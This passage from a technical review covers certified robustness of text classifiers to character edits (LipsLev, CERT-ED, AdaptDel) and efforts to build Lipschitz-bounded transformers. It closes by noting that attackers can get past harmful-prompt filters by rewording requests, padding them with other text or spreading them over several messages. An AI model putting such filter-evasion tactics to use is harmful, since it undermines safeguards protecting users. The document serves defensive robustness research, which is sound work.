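1. Before the deletion, ten windows contain that letter. Five of them start with "a" and output 5 each. The other five output −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. The total is 25.
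2. After the deletion, nine windows span the gap. Their outputs after the ReLU add up to 10.
3. All other windows keep their contents, so the margin changes by 15.

Replacements satisfy the theorem because they don't shift any characters. For insertions and deletions, pairing the windows before and after the edit gives a valid constant for a network with one convolution. This constant is the sum of the matrix norms, each multiplied by one plus the matrix's distance from a chosen central position in the window. For a window of ten, the multipliers range from 1 to 6, so this constant is at most six times the published one. For a window of five, it is at most three times as large.

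Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculate their certified accuracies with the smaller constant, so these figures may include texts that are not safe. For one edit, the paper also gives an exact figure, found by trying every possible edit of every text. LipsLev's certified accuracy never exceeds the exact figure, but both are averages over many texts, so comparing them cannot confirm that each certificate is correct.

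### How many edits did LipsLev certify?

Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained small networks that read one lowercase character at a time. Each had a single convolution, with a window of five characters for SST-2 (single sentences from film reviews) and ten for AG-News (news articles in four topics), IMDB and Fake-News. They tried the L1 (sum of absolute values), L2 and L-infinity norms for the vectors. For each dataset, the table shows the norm with which LipsLev certified the most texts at one edit.

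| Dataset and norm | Unaltered | One edit, exact | One edit, interval bounds | One edit, LipsLev | Two edits, LipsLev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News, L2 | 74.80% | 62.07% | 29.10% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2, L1 | 69.69% | 45.22% | 19.00% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| IMDB, L-infinity | 74.57% | 67.43% | 61.50% | 31.37% | 5.90% |
| Fake-News, L1 | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

On AG-News, LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per article, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit and 32 seconds for interval bounds. A single edit can produce up to 85,686 versions of an AG-News article. The interval method has to run each version through the convolution before it can compute a range, so it takes about as long as trying every edit and gives a less accurate answer. Two edits allow billions of versions, which rules out both methods. Across all datasets, LipsLev was roughly 900 to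 165,000 times as fast as the other two methods, or three to five orders of magnitude, although the paper's text gives four to seven.

At two edits, LipsLev has been checked only against an attack. Charmer, a character-level attack by the same research group, left the AG-News network with 46.47% accuracy, far above the 13.93% that LipsLev certified. The gap was much smaller on Fake-News, where accuracy under attack was 79.33% and certified accuracy was 75.33%.

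The Fake-News figures in the table come from only 50 articles, because the slower methods took more than 15 minutes per article. With LipsLev alone, the researchers tested 1,000 articles and up to ten edits. The L1 networks classified 95.9% of the unaltered articles correctly. They certified 88.9% at one edit, 56.3% at three, 15.8% at six and 4.3% at ten. The safe constant is at most six times the published one, so every article certified for six edits is safe against at least one. A valid one-edit certificate therefore covers at least 15.8% of these articles, and probably more.

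Longer texts are easier to certify. The AG-News articles that LipsLev certified against one edit averaged 259 characters, compared with 228 for the rest. For SST-2, the averages were 127 and 98. Trying every edit produced the same pattern, so the looseness of the bound does not explain the difference. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character usually changes the meaning of a long text less. The architecture probably contributes too, because it adds up evidence over all positions. An empty text gives every class a score of zero, and each character in the normalised network can add at most one to the margin, so short texts are limited to smaller margins.

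On AG-News and SST-2, both accuracy and certified accuracy fell as the number of convolutional layers increased from one to four, though less with the L2 norm. Abad Rocamora and colleagues suspect the cause is fading gradients, which also affected early 1-Lipschitz image networks. Orthogonal layers reduce that problem for images, but the researchers describe it as unsolved for the ERP distance.

### Penalising the constant or enforcing it

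Parseval training penalises departures from its constraint, while later image models enforce theirs. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared the two strategies directly for text. They trained SST-2 networks with a penalty on the product of the layer constants, using four different weights for the penalty, and compared them with LipsLev's division by the constants. These are the results for the L-infinity version at one edit, on 1,000 sentences held out from the training set:

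| Training | Product of constants | Unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2,850 | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.001 | 65 | 80.8% | 0.0% |
| Penalty weight 0.01 | 1.4 | 60.1% | 1.7% |
| Penalty weight 0.1 | 0.0 (rounded) | 56.2% | 55.7% |
| Enforced | 1.0 | 62.8% | 7.3% |

Without a penalty, the network would need a margin of 2,850 to certify a single edit. A weak penalty reduced the Lipschitz constant more than fortyfold, but the margins were still far too small for a certificate. With a penalty weight of 0.01, the network was less accurate than the network with an enforced constraint and certified fewer sentences.

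The strongest penalty gave by far the highest certified accuracy in the table, but the resulting network gives nearly every sentence the same answer. A classifier that always chooses the more common class is right for 55.7% of these sentences, and no edit can change its answer. A useless model can therefore have high certified accuracy, so the measure should be compared with the score of a constant answer. Even LipsLev's best SST-2 result on the test set, 18.69%, is poor by that standard.

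Enforcement also lowered accuracy on unaltered sentences by 26 percentage points, from 89.0% to 62.8%, only seven points better than always giving the same answer. The L1 and L2 versions did slightly better, with 65.6% and 66.6% accuracy on unaltered sentences and 10.7% and 7.2% certified.

The experiment favours enforcement but doesn't settle the question. Each penalty weight tested was ten times the previous one, and the useful range may lie between 0.01 and 0.1, where the networks went from certifying almost nothing to giving a constant answer. The penalised networks also used a learning rate of 0.01, while the enforced ones normally trained with rates of up to 100. Enforcement has the practical advantage of needing no penalty weight.

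### Deleting words at random

Randomized smoothing can also certify edits. RS-Del, a 2023 method applied to malware detection, deletes each element of a sequence with a fixed probability and takes a vote over many shortened copies. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) extends it to text and to more than two classes. It deletes whole words, so its certified radius counts inserted, deleted or replaced words.

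The certificate relies on the chance that the deletions remove every trace of the attack. Suppose the attacker replaces one word and each word has a 90% chance of deletion. In 90% of the copies the replaced word is gone, and those copies look the same as they would have without the attack. For r edits, this happens with probability 0.9ʳ. The attack can therefore shift each class's share of the vote by at most 1 − 0.9ʳ and, as with SAFER, the winner has to lead by more than twice that:

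winner's lead > 2 · (1 − 0.9ʳ)

A vote of 90% to 10% gives a lead of 0.8. Certifying against four edits requires a lead above 0.69, and five requires 0.82, so the certified radius is four words. At this deletion rate, even a unanimous vote certifies only six words. A higher rate raises the limit but leaves the classifier fewer words to work with.

With RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, CERT-ED was far more accurate than LipsLev. On AG-News, it classified 93.33% of unaltered articles correctly, compared with 94.84% for RoBERTa without smoothing. Its median certified radius was two words. A single character edit counts as at most two word edits, for example when an added space splits a word, so at least half of the articles have a certificate that covers any single character edit. On SpamAssassin, a collection of emails labelled as spam or not, the median radius was six words, the highest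 possible at that deletion rate. Smoothing lowered accuracy most on IMDB, from 93.47% to 88.26%. Huang and colleagues suggest that sentiment can depend on one word, such as "not", which the deletions may remove.

These certificates take 5,000 forward passes per text, 1,000 for the prediction and 4,000 for the radius. Each certificate has up to a 5% chance of being wrong.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues also compared LipsLev with RS-Del on their own small networks, with RS-Del deleting 90% of the characters. With the L2 version on AG-News, RS-Del cut accuracy on unaltered articles from 74.80% to 48.20% and certified only 4.60% at one edit, against 38.80% for LipsLev. On SST-2, RS-Del certified more than LipsLev, 22.40% against 14.57%. It took between 0.6 and 2.3 seconds per text. The comparison probably understates what smoothing can do, because the paper doesn't mention training the networks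 on shortened texts. CERT-ED does this because it improves performance. One IMDB result is also hard to interpret. RS-Del scored 6.9% on that two-class task, far below guessing, which suggests that most of the 1,000 test reviews belonged to one class.

### Longer radii and fewer passes

A fixed deletion rate suits some texts better than others. Deleting 90% of the words leaves two words of a 20-word review and 100 words of a 1,000-word one. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) raises the rate with length, so that longer texts keep roughly the same number of words, about 23 for IMDB. An attack that changes a text's length can also change its deletion rate, so the certificate checks every combination of insertions, deletions and replacements up to the stated radius. A second version, AdaptDel+, searches for the best number of words to keep in each range of lengths.

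The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, then the average certified radius in words.

| Dataset | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 88.26%, 2.35 | 87.99%, 2.86 | 88.06%, 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 97.81%, 5.03 | 97.73%, 6.25 | 96.93%, 12.35 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 98.20%, 4.94 | 97.88%, 5.65 | 95.09%, 10.69 |

AdaptDel+ more than doubled the average radius on two datasets but lowered accuracy by one to three percentage points. The same paper criticises LipsLev for covering only convolutional networks and for much lower accuracy and robustness. Part of that difference comes from RoBERTa, which is far larger than LipsLev's networks and was pretrained on a great deal of other text.

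Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, reduce the number of passes by weakening the guarantee. They first run the full CERT-ED certificate on a small set of unlabelled texts. Then they choose a confidence threshold that the classifier rarely exceeds on randomly shortened copies of the texts that CERT-ED could not certify. For a new text, they use one pass on a single shortened copy to decide whether to approve the prediction. Choosing the predicted class still takes a vote over 50 copies, so the total is 51 passes.

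The guarantee is an average over texts. With the usual setting, at most 5% of future texts should receive approval after an attack has changed their prediction. The guarantee does not apply to any particular text, and the error rate may be higher for some classes. On AG-News with one inserted word, the method approved and correctly classified 66.3% of articles, compared with 84.7% for the full certificate. With three inserted words, the figures were 23.5% and 60.3%.

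A certificate in embedding space can be much weaker than either kind of edit certificate. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies a toy text classifier against changes of up to 0.0001 in each embedding value, well below the average change it measures from dropping one letter of a word.

Extending LipsLev to current language models would require bounds for both the transformer and the tokenizer, which groups characters into tokens before the transformer processes them. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (2026) bounds how far one edit can change the sequence of tokens.

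## Can transformers and language models be made Lipschitz?

Researchers have trained small language models with a Lipschitz bound that holds throughout training. So far, models with a bound small enough to be meaningful have lost much of their accuracy, and a model that kept its accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

These models are transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer represents a text as a list of vectors, one per token, and passes the list through a stack of blocks. Each block contains self-attention, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network consists of linear layers and activations, so the methods for image classifiers also work there. According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant.

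### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

Self-attention replaces each token's vector with a weighted average that draws on all the tokens:

1. Multiply each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v.
2. To update token i, score every token j by the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query.
3. Apply a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one.
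4. Average the values with these weights.

The attention weights depend on the input, which can make the output arbitrarily sensitive to small changes. For example, suppose three tokens have the single numbers 0, 10 and −10 as their vectors, and every weight matrix is 1. The first token's query is 0, so all its scores are 0, its three attention weights are equal and its output is 0. If the first token moves to 0.1, its scores become 0.01, 1 and −1. Its attention weights become 0.25, 0.66 and 0.09, and its output rises to about 5.8, which is 58 times as far as the token moved. If the other two tokens are 100 and −100, moving the first by only 0.01 moves its output by about 57.5, or 5,750 times as far.

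For tokens 0, s and −s, the slope at zero is 1/3 + 2s²/3, where 2s²/3 is the variance of the three numbers. The slope grows without limit as s grows, so self-attention has no Lipschitz constant. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved this for all nonzero weight matrices and every p-norm, the family that includes L2 and L-infinity. It also showed that adding fixed vectors to the queries and keys does not make self-attention Lipschitz.

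### Distances, limited inputs and penalties

Kim and colleagues propose scoring tokens by distance instead:

score = −‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖² / √d

A distant token now gets almost no weight. In the example with tokens 0, 10 and −10, the scores are 0, −100 and −100, so the first token keeps almost all the weight, and moving it by 0.1 moves the output by 0.1. For tokens 0, s and −s, the slope at zero is at most about 1.65 for any s.

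This works only if queries and keys share one weight matrix. Each token's query then equals its own key, so distant tokens cannot dominate the average. With two different matrices, a query can be closer to the keys of two widely separated tokens than to its own key, and those tokens can again dominate the average.

The bound still grows with the number of tokens N, like log N in the L-infinity norm and like √N · log N in L2. For a single layer with one attention head, d = 64, weight matrices of norm one and 1,024 tokens, the L2 formula gives about 75. The factor √N may be an artefact of the proof, because a numerical search for the input where the layer's output changes fastest suggested slower growth, but the search was not conclusive.

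Kim and colleagues tested the new attention on next-character prediction, using a fixed learning rate. Its best test loss was 1.008, against 1.017 for dot-product attention. It trained stably with 18 layers, while dot-product attention failed beyond 10. Dividing each attention layer by its bound, so that its constant is at most one, raised the loss of a four-layer model from 1.040 to 1.135. Increasing the depth to 16 layers lowered the loss to 1.029. The purpose was to build invertible layers. The residual sum around each attention layer can still double the bound.

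Another option is to keep dot-product attention but limit its inputs. A smooth function has a finite Lipschitz constant on any closed and bounded region, so attention has one when its inputs are limited this way. Luo and colleagues collect several formulas for bounding it. In one, by Castin, Ablin and Peyré, the bound grows with the square of the largest allowed input size and roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. Kim and colleagues point out that this approach is difficult in deep models because the range of each layer's inputs depends on the weights of all the layers before it. Squeezing the inputs into a fixed range with a sigmoid would solve this, but the sigmoid's gradients can become very small.

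Luo and colleagues also describe JaSMin, a 2025 method that penalises the slope of the softmax during training. The slope reaches its maximum of 1/2 when two tokens share the weight equally. It is close to zero when one token takes all the weight, and 1/n when n tokens share it equally. Like the Parseval penalty, JaSMin discourages sensitivity without enforcing a limit on it.

### Layer normalization and LipsFormer

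Most transformers also use layer normalization, which rescales each token's vector:

output = γ · (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) + β

The mean and variance are those of the vector's own entries, γ and β are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε is zero, the vector (1.001, 0.999) becomes (1, −1), and (0.999, 1.001) becomes (−1, 1). The inputs are 0.0028 apart and the outputs 2.8 apart, a thousandfold increase, and this factor grows without limit as the entries get closer together.

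Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *LipsFormer*, conclude that layer normalization is not Lipschitz, while Kim and colleagues prove that it is. Both are right, because Qi, Wang and colleagues leave out ε and Kim and colleagues require it to be positive. When γ is 1, the L2 constant is 1/√ε, or about 316 for a typical ε of 0.00001. Twenty-four such layers would multiply a layer-by-layer bound by about 10⁶⁰.

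Layer normalization also limits the norm of its output vectors, so attention placed directly after it receives only bounded inputs. An ordinary transformer with this arrangement therefore has a finite Lipschitz constant for texts of a fixed length, provided ε is positive. Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant is unhelpful if it is very large.

LipsFormer, a transformer for images, changes four components:

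- CenterNorm replaces layer normalization. It subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.
- Cosine attention rescales queries, keys and values to a length of about one, so the scores depend on angles instead of lengths.
- Each residual block computes x + α · block(x), with α starting at a small value such as 0.1 or 0.2.
- Spectral normalization gives the weight matrices a norm of one at the start of training only.

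Small values of α stop the residual sums from doubling the bound at every block. If the network has M blocks, α = 1/M, and κ is the largest constant of any block, then the network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)^M, which is less than e^κ. If κ is 1, the bound stays below 2.72 at any depth.

However, the proven bound for cosine attention is far above 1. It grows with N²/√ε, where N is the number of tokens and ε now prevents division by zero when a query or key is rescaled. The bound for one layer is about 390 million with 128 tokens, an ε of 10⁻⁶, weight matrices of norm one and cosines multiplied by 12 before the softmax. Luo and colleagues say cosine attention is still not globally Lipschitz because the bound grows with the length of the sequence, but it is Lipschitz for a fixed number of tokens.

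LipsFormer was more accurate than comparable transformers on ImageNet. Its smallest version reached 83.5%, against 82.7% for CSwin, the design it builds on. It also trained without warm-up, the usual gradual increase in the learning rate at the start. In shorter runs without warm-up, training diverged with dot-product attention and failed to converge with layer normalization. These experiments concern stable training. The weights and α can change during training, so the initial bound does not carry over to the finished model, although Qi and colleagues note that α and γ could be kept within a fixed range.

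### Capping the weights during training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) enforce the bound throughout training. Their method relies on Muon, a recent optimiser. Muon uses a polynomial iteration, like the Parseval correction, to push all singular values of each update towards one, then multiplies the result by the learning rate η. If the polynomial never pushes a singular value above one, no update can raise a weight matrix's spectral norm by more than η. No such limit is known for AdamW, the more common optimiser.

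Even ordinary weight decay then sets a ceiling. If each step multiplies the weights by 1 − λη and the update adds at most η, the norm w stops growing when

w(1 − λη) + η = w

which gives w = 1/λ. A weight decay of 0.1 therefore caps the norm at 10.

Weight decay shrinks all singular values by the same proportion. Newhouse and colleagues wanted to lower only the large ones, so they designed the spectral soft cap, which applies two polynomials in turn to each singular value s:

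s → s − αs³, then s → s + αs³

Like the Parseval polynomial (1 + β)s − βs³, these polynomials contain only odd powers, so a computer can apply them to all singular values at once by multiplying matrices, but they change small values much less. Suppose the ceiling is 1 and an update has raised a singular value to 1.1. A soft cap with α = 0.159 brings it back to 1 and changes a value of 0.5 only to 0.498. A Parseval correction would need β = 0.43 to bring 1.1 back to 1, and it would raise 0.5 to 0.66.

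Unlike Parseval training, the soft cap also guarantees that every singular value stays below the ceiling. Muon limits the size of each update, so one can solve a fourth-degree equation for the smallest α that ensures this.

Newhouse and colleagues compared seven ways of controlling the weights in small fully connected CIFAR-10 networks trained with Muon. Spectral normalization, the soft cap and a sharper version of the cap gave accuracies within one percentage point of that with ordinary weight decay. The others, including a method that pushes all singular values towards one, were within four points. In a larger set of 2,400 runs, which included small transformers, weight decay and spectral normalization gave lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds with Muon than with AdamW.

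### Two networks under attack

Newhouse and colleagues also attacked two of the CIFAR-10 networks, both about 45% accurate on unaltered pictures. The network trained with Muon and the soft cap had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test pictures, the Muon network's accuracy fell more gradually as the L2 size of the attack increased. The probability it assigned to the correct class started lower but also fell more slowly.

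This test compares only two networks, and they differ in optimiser as well as constraint, so the smaller bound may not be the only reason their results differ. Both are far less accurate than the convolutional networks in earlier sections.

The two bounds use the root mean square (RMS) of a vector's entries instead of its L2 length. The networks have 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, so multiplying by √(10/3072) converts the bounds to L2, giving about 0.87 and 435. For a margin of 0.5, the first bound would certify a radius of about 0.41 on the scale of the network's inputs, and the second would certify 0.0008. Newhouse and colleagues reported accuracy under attack but no certified radii.

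### A language model with a bound of 10

The transformers in the same paper have no layer normalization. They replace each residual sum with a weighted average, as Parseval networks do, but with fixed weights. With 24 residual connections, the average is

(23/24) · x + (1/24) · block(x)

The direct path keeps about 36% of the signal after all 24.

Newhouse and colleagues divide attention's dot products by d instead of √d. Earlier work had shown that this makes attention 1-Lipschitz if no query, key or value has an RMS above one. Newhouse and colleagues extend the result to larger vectors, for which the Lipschitz bound is the size of the values times the size of the queries or keys, whichever is larger. Changing a token affects its query, key and value, so they also divide attention's output by three.

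The first test used a model with 2 million parameters that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a Lipschitz bound below 2, the model reached 60% accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline had a loss of 1.47, although it may not have been carefully tuned.

The larger models have 145 million parameters and predict the next token of web text. The baseline comes from a public contest to train such a model as quickly as possible, so it is well tuned. "Ceiling" is the highest norm allowed for a weight matrix, rescaled for the matrix's shape.

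| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalization, ceiling 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 3.280 | 160 |
| Soft cap, ceiling 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization, ceiling 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 3.582 | 103 |
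| LipsFormer components | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1% | 4.130 | 61 |
| Spectral normalization, ceiling 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 5.047 | 14 |

The model with a bound of 10 is much worse than the baseline. Its loss of 5.047 corresponds to choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline's loss of 3.280. Matching the baseline took four times as much training text and a bound with 265 digits. Both models used spectral normalization, not the new soft cap.

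Some of the bounds need correcting. Under spectral normalization, the weight norms exceeded their limit by around 10%, so a strict bound has to use the measured norms. The formula for feed-forward blocks also divides by 1.1289 one time too many, which could understate the smallest bound by about 6%. For LipsFormer, Newhouse and colleagues used the head dimension of 128 where the theorem requires the number of tokens, so the true bound is even higher for longer texts. They also had to choose a positive ε because LipsFormer's official code sets it to zero, in which case there may be no finite bound.

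### Why the activations stay small

The bound of 10²⁶⁴ assumes the worst case happens in every layer at once. With a ceiling of 16 on each matrix, the two matrices in a feed-forward block can enlarge a vector about 227 times. Averaging the result with the direct path reduces this to about tenfold for the whole block. An attention block, which divides its output by three, can enlarge a vector about 4.5 times. If every matrix reached its ceiling and always received a vector in the direction it stretches most, activations could reach about 10²⁰ by the last block. The attention bound grows with the square of the activation size, and the final bound multiplies these terms across all attention layers.

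Real text is far from this case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest activation was 160. The baseline's 148,480 is partly due to its activation function, which squares positive inputs and would turn 385 into about 148,000. Another baseline without a Lipschitz bound reached only 1,464.

Small activations are useful for computing with low-precision numbers, but a model with small activations can still be sensitive to its input. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1, but its slope reaches 1,000.

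### Stable training without certificates

The clearest benefit so far is stable training. Newhouse and colleagues' architecture trained steadily with weight constraints, even without the usual normalization layers, but diverged when they removed the constraints. Stable training only requires the model to behave well on the data and weights seen during training, whereas a certificate has to cover the worst possible input.

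With a bound of 10²⁶⁴, a margin of 10 would certify a radius of roughly 10⁻²⁶³, which is too small to store as a standard 32-bit floating-point number. Even a bound of 10 is too large to certify a single token swap. The token vectors have an RMS of one, so two unrelated ones are about 1.4 apart, and swapping one for the other could change the model's scores by up to 14 in RMS. The scores have an RMS of about 8, if only the final scaling factor of 8 enlarges them. The bound therefore allows one swapped token to replace all the scores with unrelated ones.

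In 2026, Luo and colleagues still described constraining a transformer's Lipschitz constant as an open research problem. Hu and colleagues left attention out of LipNeXt because it "lacks straightforward Lipschitz control". Theoretical work has begun with *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). It cites two designs presented as certifiably robust: LipShiFT, a 2025 vision transformer that uses shifts, and a transformer with 1-Lipschitz self-attention. For images, at least, a small change to the input vectors corresponds to a small change in the picture.

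### From token vectors to edited text

A language model's tokenizer makes this correspondence much weaker. Many tokenizers start from single characters and merge common neighbours using a fixed list of rules. Suppose the rules merge "t" and "h" into "th", then "th" and "e" into "the". The word "the" is then one token, but the misspelling "tge" is three, because no rule applies. This one-character change also moves every later token two places. Most transformers encode a token's position as well as its identity, so the shift can affect the rest of the text.

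Newhouse and colleagues' bound compares two lists of vectors with the same number of tokens, so it does not cover edits that change the number of tokens. LipsLev, the certified classifier for character edits, avoids the tokenizer by reading characters. A transformer can also read characters, as the Shakespeare model does, but insertions remain difficult. A convolution covers only a few neighbouring characters at a time, so most windows keep their contents after an edit. In attention, one inserted token with a high score can take most of the weight away from the other tokens throughout the text.

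Generated text raises another problem, because a model produces an answer one token at a time and feeds each token back as input. If it always chooses the highest-scoring token, certifying every step proves that the whole answer stays the same, but a single uncertified step breaks this guarantee. If each step had a 99% chance of being certifiable, independently of the others, only about 13% of 200-token answers would be certified in full.

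Many of these steps will have tiny margins for harmless reasons. If the model gives "big" a probability of 30% and "large" 28%, their scores differ by only 0.07, so a very small change can reverse their order without affecting the meaning. When the model samples tokens at random, as chatbots usually do, even an unchanged prompt can produce different answers. A useful guarantee would have to cover the answer's meaning or safety instead of its exact wording, and another model or rule would be needed to judge that.

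An edit certificate is easier to apply to a filter that labels prompts as harmful or harmless, because the filter is a text classifier. The certificate could guarantee that a few misspellings will not get a blocked prompt through. But attackers can reword a request completely, surround it with other text or spread it over several messages, and the result may not be close to any prompt that the filter blocks. Enlarging the certified radius would not solve this, because a harmful prompt and a harmless one can differ by a single word.
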